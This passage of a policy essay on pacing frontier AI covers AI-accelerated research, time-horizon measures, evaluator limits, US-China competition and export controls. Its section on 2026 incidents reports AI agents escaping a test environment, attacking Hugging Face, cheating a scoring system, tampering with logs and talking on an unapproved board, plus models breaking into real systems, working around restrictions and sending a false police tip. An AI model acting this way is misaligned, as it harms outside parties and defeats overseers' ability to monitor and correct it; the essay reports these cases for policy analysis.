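The government's best argument is that it is more accountable than Amodei, who was not elected. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces. Commanders also need to know that software will work in an emergency without the supplier objecting to how they use it. The department added that it had no interest in illegal surveillance and already had a policy requiring appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

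Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. It said current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone, which a developer is in a good position to know. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law was out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Officials once lacked the staff to read all these records, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Because the law allows this, a promise to obey the law offers little protection against it.

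The limits companies set on the use of their AI are a weak safeguard. Other suppliers can replace a company that refuses, as OpenAI did within hours, and a developer can see little of what happens on a classified network. Companies also drop their limits. Google withdrew from a military project on drone footage in 2018 and promised not to build AI for weapons, then abandoned the promise in 2025. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and answer the objection about accountability. Until there is one, a company's refusal at least brings the question to public attention.

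None of this justifies the supply-chain label, which the United States had previously used against foreign companies suspected of serving hostile governments. A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere, as Judge Lin observed. The government instead punished the seller, which discouraged other companies from telling it what their models can't safely do.

### Where an early lead helps defenders

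An early lead is useful to defenders if they can finish their work before the lead ends. The table is based on an assumed lead of four months, or about 120 days, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of how soon frontier abilities become widely available.

| | Software | Biology | Military and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs besides a model | A computer and a reachable target | A laboratory, materials and skill | Armed forces or an intelligence service able to use it |
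| Typical time to repair | 43 days | 342 days for the Moderna vaccine, 100 as a goal | Years or decades for major equipment |
| Done within a 120-day lead? | Often | Screening can improve, but a vaccine is unlikely | Networks and software only |
| Who gains from the lead | Mostly defenders, if they repair what they find | Defenders, at a few checkpoints | Whichever state has it, for defence or attack |

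A lead in AI helps defenders most in software. In biology, the need for physical work protects defenders more than a lead does. Governments would do better to use the time they have on screening and stockpiles than to wait for a better model to design a cure.

In military use, "defenders first" has no agreed meaning, because each state regards itself as the defender. Finding software flaws first may even leave the public less safe if an intelligence agency keeps them secret for its own attacks. For example, the US National Security Agency had reportedly used the flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years before somebody stole and published the agency's tools. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw years earlier if the agency had reported it.

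The June 2026 executive order does not guarantee its trusted partners a minimum head start. If repairs keep taking 43 days, these partners need at least six weeks after software makers write the fixes, and hospitals that depend on volunteer-run software will need longer.

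## Whether AI research is outrunning oversight

Repairs, government reviews and new laws take time, while the leading AI companies are trying to develop new models faster by having AI do more of the research. If they succeed, AI will change more during a 30-day test or a two-year legislative process. Researchers agree that AI does a growing share of this research, but disagree about how much it has sped up progress.

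### How AI could speed up its own development

To improve a model, researchers repeatedly think of a change, code it, test it in a small training run and use the result to decide what to try next. IFP divides the skills involved into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

AI already does much of the engineering in AI research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

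Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If agents write longer programs than people do for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

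Compute limits research because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, explains the effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because better methods get more out of the same compute. Suppose each source contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without buying chips any faster, a company must triple the contribution from better methods.

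If research work and chips for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, tripling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes nine times as much research work, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easiest ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. On the same assumptions, a hundredfold increase in research work would speed up discovery only tenfold, so a shortage of chips would slow discovery but not stop it.

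Suitable training data could also run short. Companies have made models much better at programming and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a wise choice, so research taste is harder to train. IFP adds that even fully automated research might only maintain the current pace of progress.

### Time horizons

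METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, with a bonus for speed or success.
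2. It averages the times of those who succeed to get the length of each task.
3. It gives the same tasks to AI models, with no time limit.
4. It fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. For example, a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a *k* of 0.85 would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks but about 24% of 64-hour ones.

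OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR has since judged that leading models probably reach 16 hours or more at 50% success, and three to four hours at 80%.

The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth has been faster recently. As of October 2026, METR's fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. The table applies both rates to some of the government processes described earlier.

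| Process | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review under the June 2026 order | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 120 days for the Super Intelligence Force to settle its approach | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect | 6 times | 19 times |
| Two years to pass a law | 11 times | 50 times |

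The elevenfold figure assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, which gives 24 ÷ 7, or about 3.4, doublings in two years. That growth would raise a 16-hour horizon to about 175 hours, or a month of full-time work. If legislators took two years to pass a law designed for an assistant that could do two days' work, the law would apply to one that could do a month's work.

A horizon eleven times as long does not make a model eleven times as useful or dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looks. The problem is smaller for current models, because above 30 minutes the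 difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human.

The measure is also running out of suitable tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. For the longest tasks, researchers have often had to guess how long a person would need. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert, METR's review of runs on tasks longer than eight hours found that at least 16% of the apparent successes were illegitimate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

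### Whether progress has accelerated

A steady doubling would already be fast, but the rate itself may be rising. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. IFP reports that the company's Mythos models set a new, steeper trend on its internal benchmarks. Over eight months, Anthropic's models also became much better at open-ended tasks from its technical staff's work, where the model has to choose an approach as well as carry it out. On one unsolved problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The difference is striking, but the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

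In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

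Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI could plausibly have caused the doubling. It told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks the company already has.

The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost no increase to explain.

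IFP also notes that, as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in its independent tests. One possible reason is that outsiders can mostly test only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) However, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic only from about 1.7 to 1.9, so they explain only a small part of the disagreement.

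Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gave models few attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it includes most of this faster growth. If both findings are right, Anthropic's progress has sped up a second time, and its models are improving about 3.6 times as fast as the best models did in 2022 to 2024. This figure is rough because the two groups use different indexes.

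Evidence from everyday work is less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises OpenAI's measurements from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with estimates, extrapolated from benchmarks, of how long a task AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured in its own.

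Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of ordinary office work. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while real research often has neither. The comparison is weaker evidence against acceleration, because a benchmark can greatly overstate the horizon and still measure its growth rate correctly. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

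METR found the same weakness in judgment in its November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose very quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment and the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize results quoted in two of Mowshowitz's November essays put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard setup, and Astra at 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The rise shows how quickly a test can become obsolete, but it is weak evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating,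 because scores on most tests stay near zero until models reach the necessary level and then rise sharply, even if the models are improving steadily.

The evidence for a recent acceleration is fairly good for Anthropic and for tasks with checkable answers. It is much weaker for the industry as a whole and for research taste, which full automation depends on.

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by several years. IFP cites a METR estimate that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the source of that estimate as one researcher's simplified model, published nine months before the Anthropic assessment. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's results implies that it is less than a year away. Cautious forecasts have recently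 underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, but the best model had already reached half that in February.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when its agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days, while the public had believed there were only one or two. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board.

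Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, because they were trying to cheat on a test. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat, and they then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept it. They also tried to tamper with the logs that investigators rely on.

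Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was arguing for slower development when he made this forecast, but the agents' persistence is well documented.

Whatever monitoring OpenAI had did not stop the attack for six days, and the public learned its full scale more than six weeks later. OpenAI and two outside groups published their reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

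Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

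Anthropic reported more cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, and no one in the company was looking for that mistake. The shortest wait in Amodei's November plan is also two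 months.

### Models that companies use only internally

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased OpenAI models. Most rules for frontier models would not have applied to these models, because lawmakers usually regulate a product when it reaches customers. The review in the June 2026 order, most of the EU's duties and California's published reports all depend on a developer sharing or releasing a model. California also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it can't stop them from using a model.

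This approach makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse a model, but it fails if the danger comes from the model's own actions or from the company using it to speed up research. An AI company's employees may give an agent access to source code, computing clusters and other models months before any customer can use it. The company then has a reason to keep its best model private for as long as the model is worth more to its research than it would earn from sales.

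Before the July incident, METR had warned that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR based this conclusion on a study of the companies' most capable internal models (*Progress Report*, 2026).

Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

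OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the company might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, and rules that take effect only on release therefore leave a gap. A company whose model would fail a strict release test can avoid the test by keeping the model for research. For this reason, the stronger bills and pacing proposals described earlier would cover internal use.

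### What outside evaluators can check

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with a company's help. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on internal benchmarks, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

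*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used its access to compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the public report alone.

Others cannot fully check METR's conclusions, however, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if the evidence describes effective research methods. But without that evidence, Congress and the public have to trust METR's judgment. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

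METR's findings about Anthropic's models were out of date by the time it published them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If time horizons double every 129 days, they had grown by about 80% in the meantime, leaving little time to act on an early warning.

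Investigating an incident is harder still. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Even working eight hours a day, each would have had to read about eight items a minute to get through 70,000 messages and files. Investigators therefore have to read a sample or use software to search for suspicious passages. They can establish what the agents did, but six days is very little time to find out why.

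METR has since set out what it would need to find the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. For a frontier model, this could take far longer than the 30 days in the June order.

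A short test is also bad at detecting rare behaviour. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a single case. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a company that ran 1,200 agents would have about a 70% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once. Runs that take hours or days also produce long records, which someone has to check for cheating.

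More runs would not help if the tests left out the conditions that caused the behaviour. The agents in July planned their attacks together over a shared message board, so a tester who ran the same model 3,000 times, one agent at a time, could have missed the danger.

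## Whether one country can slow down without falling behind

A government can give evaluators more time by making its companies slow down, but if it does this alone, a rival may catch up. American companies lead their Chinese rivals by several months, so the United States could probably slow down for a few months by itself without falling behind. A delay of a year or more would be much safer if China slowed down too, but so far the two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

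### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop AI slowly or to race. The scores in this table are invented and show how well each country does overall, in wealth and security.

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If A expects B to go slow, A gets 8 by going slow and 10 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by going slow and 4 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way. So both race and get 4 each, though each would have got 8 if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

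Now suppose a country that races alone is likely to have a serious accident, which cuts its score from 10 to 6. A country that expects its rival to go slow now does better by going slow too, because 8 is more than 6. But a country that expects its rival to race still prefers 4 to 2, so mutual racing remains stable as well. The outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will go slow with probability *p*, A should go slow when

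8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above one half. Inspections can lower this threshold. If A could notice early that B was racing and partly catch up, so that being left behind scored 3 instead of 2, A would need to believe only that the chance of B going slow was above one third.

Restraint can also be worthwhile, even without the risk of an accident, if the countries choose again every few months and can see what the other did. A country that races alone then gains 2 points once but loses 4 in every later round, because its rival starts racing too. This argument fails if a single round of racing could produce a permanent lead.

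People who disagree about slowing down mostly disagree about these scores. President Trump thinks the prize is enormous and doesn't believe the danger of an accident is real. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and he has compared fears of AI to "hoaxes". The first version of the game fits these beliefs, while advocates of pacing believe in the second. Analysts told ABC News that uncontrolled AI would threaten both countries, but they disagreed about how likely it was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

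An uncertain danger can change the choice, but only if leaders believe in it. If an accident would reduce the lone racer's score to zero, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once the chance of an accident is above 20%. An accident could also harm the country that had slowed down, which gives both countries a stronger reason to want an agreement but doesn't make slowing down alone any safer.

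### How large the American lead is

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 129 days, a seven-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks about three times as long. Such estimates use release dates, so they may understate the lead when American companies don't release their strongest models.

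The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took 90 days at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger. Chinese developers can combine several sites and rent computing power abroad, so comparing single sites exaggerates their disadvantage. But a broader 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues also found a large gap, with about 75% of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15% in China.

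China has plenty of electricity, but its main shortage is chips. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 production would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Netherlands has never let it sell them to China. Chinese factories therefore have to use older machines in more steps, which wastes more chips. They also struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

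### How Chinese developers stay close

China trails the United States by less than its much smaller supply of computing power would suggest. Its engineers have made up for part of the shortfall with efficient methods of their own, which American companies have studied. Chinese engineers also benefit from American work in several ways.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If each answer was 1,000 words long, the answers would amount to less than 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But a model learns far more from a worked solution to a hard programming problem than from an ordinary web page of the same length. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this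 complaint, though it also has the account records.

Distillation is cheap, but it works only on models that the developer can query, and a student model usually stays somewhat behind its teacher. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese developers could not distil them.

China could close the gap at once by stealing the weights of the best American model, though it would still need chips to run the model and researchers to improve it. Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen a frontier model. But in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A slowdown would make theft more valuable, because the stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer, so companies that slow down need better security.

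Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries. A developer in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any, a practice that American export rules long allowed.

All this leads some advocates of pacing to argue that a slower United States would also slow China. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its distillation traffic to that model within a day. If there had been no new model, MiniMax would have had less to learn from. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and develops AI at half its normal speed for a year:

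| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | China's progress, in months at its normal speed | American lead after the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 month |
| Half | 9 | 4 months |
| All | 6 | 7 months |

Nobody has measured this share. It is probably well above zero, given how much distillation Anthropic found, and well below one, because Chinese companies do original research.

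Even in the worst case, some proposals for slowing AI development would delay the United States by less than its current lead. In the modelling described earlier, a 60-day wait before each new model helps build the next postponed superintelligence by about four months. The United States could probably accept that delay alone and stay ahead, if its companies guard their model weights. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the lead, so it would require either an agreement with China or some way of holding China back.

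### Export controls on chips

American export controls are the main attempt to hold China back. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, decides which chips are covered mainly by giving each a score. The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, far above the main threshold of 4,800 in place since 2023. The rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, including those from the Taiwanese factories that make nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Other rules restrict the machines and memory that China needs to make its own AI chips.

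Presidents have changed the rules several times, and each change led companies or the Chinese government to adapt.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Stricter thresholds that cover those versions | Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20 |
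| April 2025 | A licence for the H20 too | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed if Nvidia pays the government 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | The H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20, allowed for a 25% payment | Chinese customs held up deliveries, and in late February Nvidia had yet to earn revenue from them |
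| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). It is meant to stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres to get round the earlier rules. A data-centre owner in Malaysia now has to ask who its customers are as well as where its chips are going.

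The reversals have weakened the policy. A control meant to protect national security is hard to explain to allies if a company can remove it by sharing its revenue. China has also learned to bargain, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics. In a truce a few weeks later, China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

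There is good evidence that the controls have an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power.

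Smuggling reduces the effect of export controls. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors revealed a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

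The main argument against the controls is that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that more curbs will only push Chinese companies to build their own AI industry. In one sign of this, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets customers, money and engineers who know how to program its chips.

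China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States tightened export controls in 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for one in 2015, and Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip even when Washington allowed them. The controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can make. China will therefore probably have less computing power for some years and a stronger domestic chip industry later. This is a good tradeoff for the United States if the most dangerous developments in AI come within a few years, as many supporters of pacing expect, but a bad one if they take decades.

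### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed under Trump only after he visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together on governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) described Chinese scholars' hope that the two sides would move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical risk management.

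Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two leaders established the dialogue, planned its next round for November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments published nearly the same text, but the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

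The day after the visit ended, Trump ruled out closer cooperation. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In terms of the game, he turned down an offer of mutual restraint because he expected to win, which makes sense only if the lead is secure and the race is safe.

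Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, was more positive in November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he also said the two countries' interests would not always align. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow development.

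An incident channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt message that it was an accident might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert. A government also can't report an incident that the AI company hasn't noticed, and having a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

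Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi's support for safety does not mean that China supports a slowdown. After Amodei published his September essay, Beijing said calls for one came from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. He was objecting more to hostility towards China than to slower development. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, and he wants to withhold chips from China while asking it to accept limits.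 To Beijing, this looks like an attempt to freeze the race while the United States is ahead.

China also risks little by calling for cooperation, because a follower loses less than the leader if both slow down. It has not publicly offered to limit its own developers or to let foreigners inspect its data centres, and either offer would make its sincerity easier to judge.

### What an agreement could verify

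The Cold War is a useful precedent for checking that a rival keeps its promises. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American one. They could check what left each factory without learning how the missiles worked. AI inspectors would similarly need to confirm what a data centre was doing without reading the model's weights.

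| What to check | How | How well it works today |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a very large data centre exists | Satellite images, cooling equipment, electricity supply | Well |
| How many chips it contains | Inspectors count them and compare serial numbers with sales records | Well, if the owner lets them in and the sales records are complete |
| Where a chip is | The chip answers a signal from a server whose position is known | Possible, but few chips are set up for it |
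| Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Records of the work, or devices that watch traffic between chips | Experimental |
| Whether researchers have found a better method | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Poorly |

The location check uses the speed of light. If a chip replies to a server within five milliseconds, it can't be more than about 750 kilometres away. Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025. Chinese regulators had summoned the company that summer to ask whether its H20 chip contained a way to track it or switch it off. China is unlikely to trust a device that only Americans have designed, so the two countries would need to design one together or each examine the other's.

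Checking the work itself is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with these steps:

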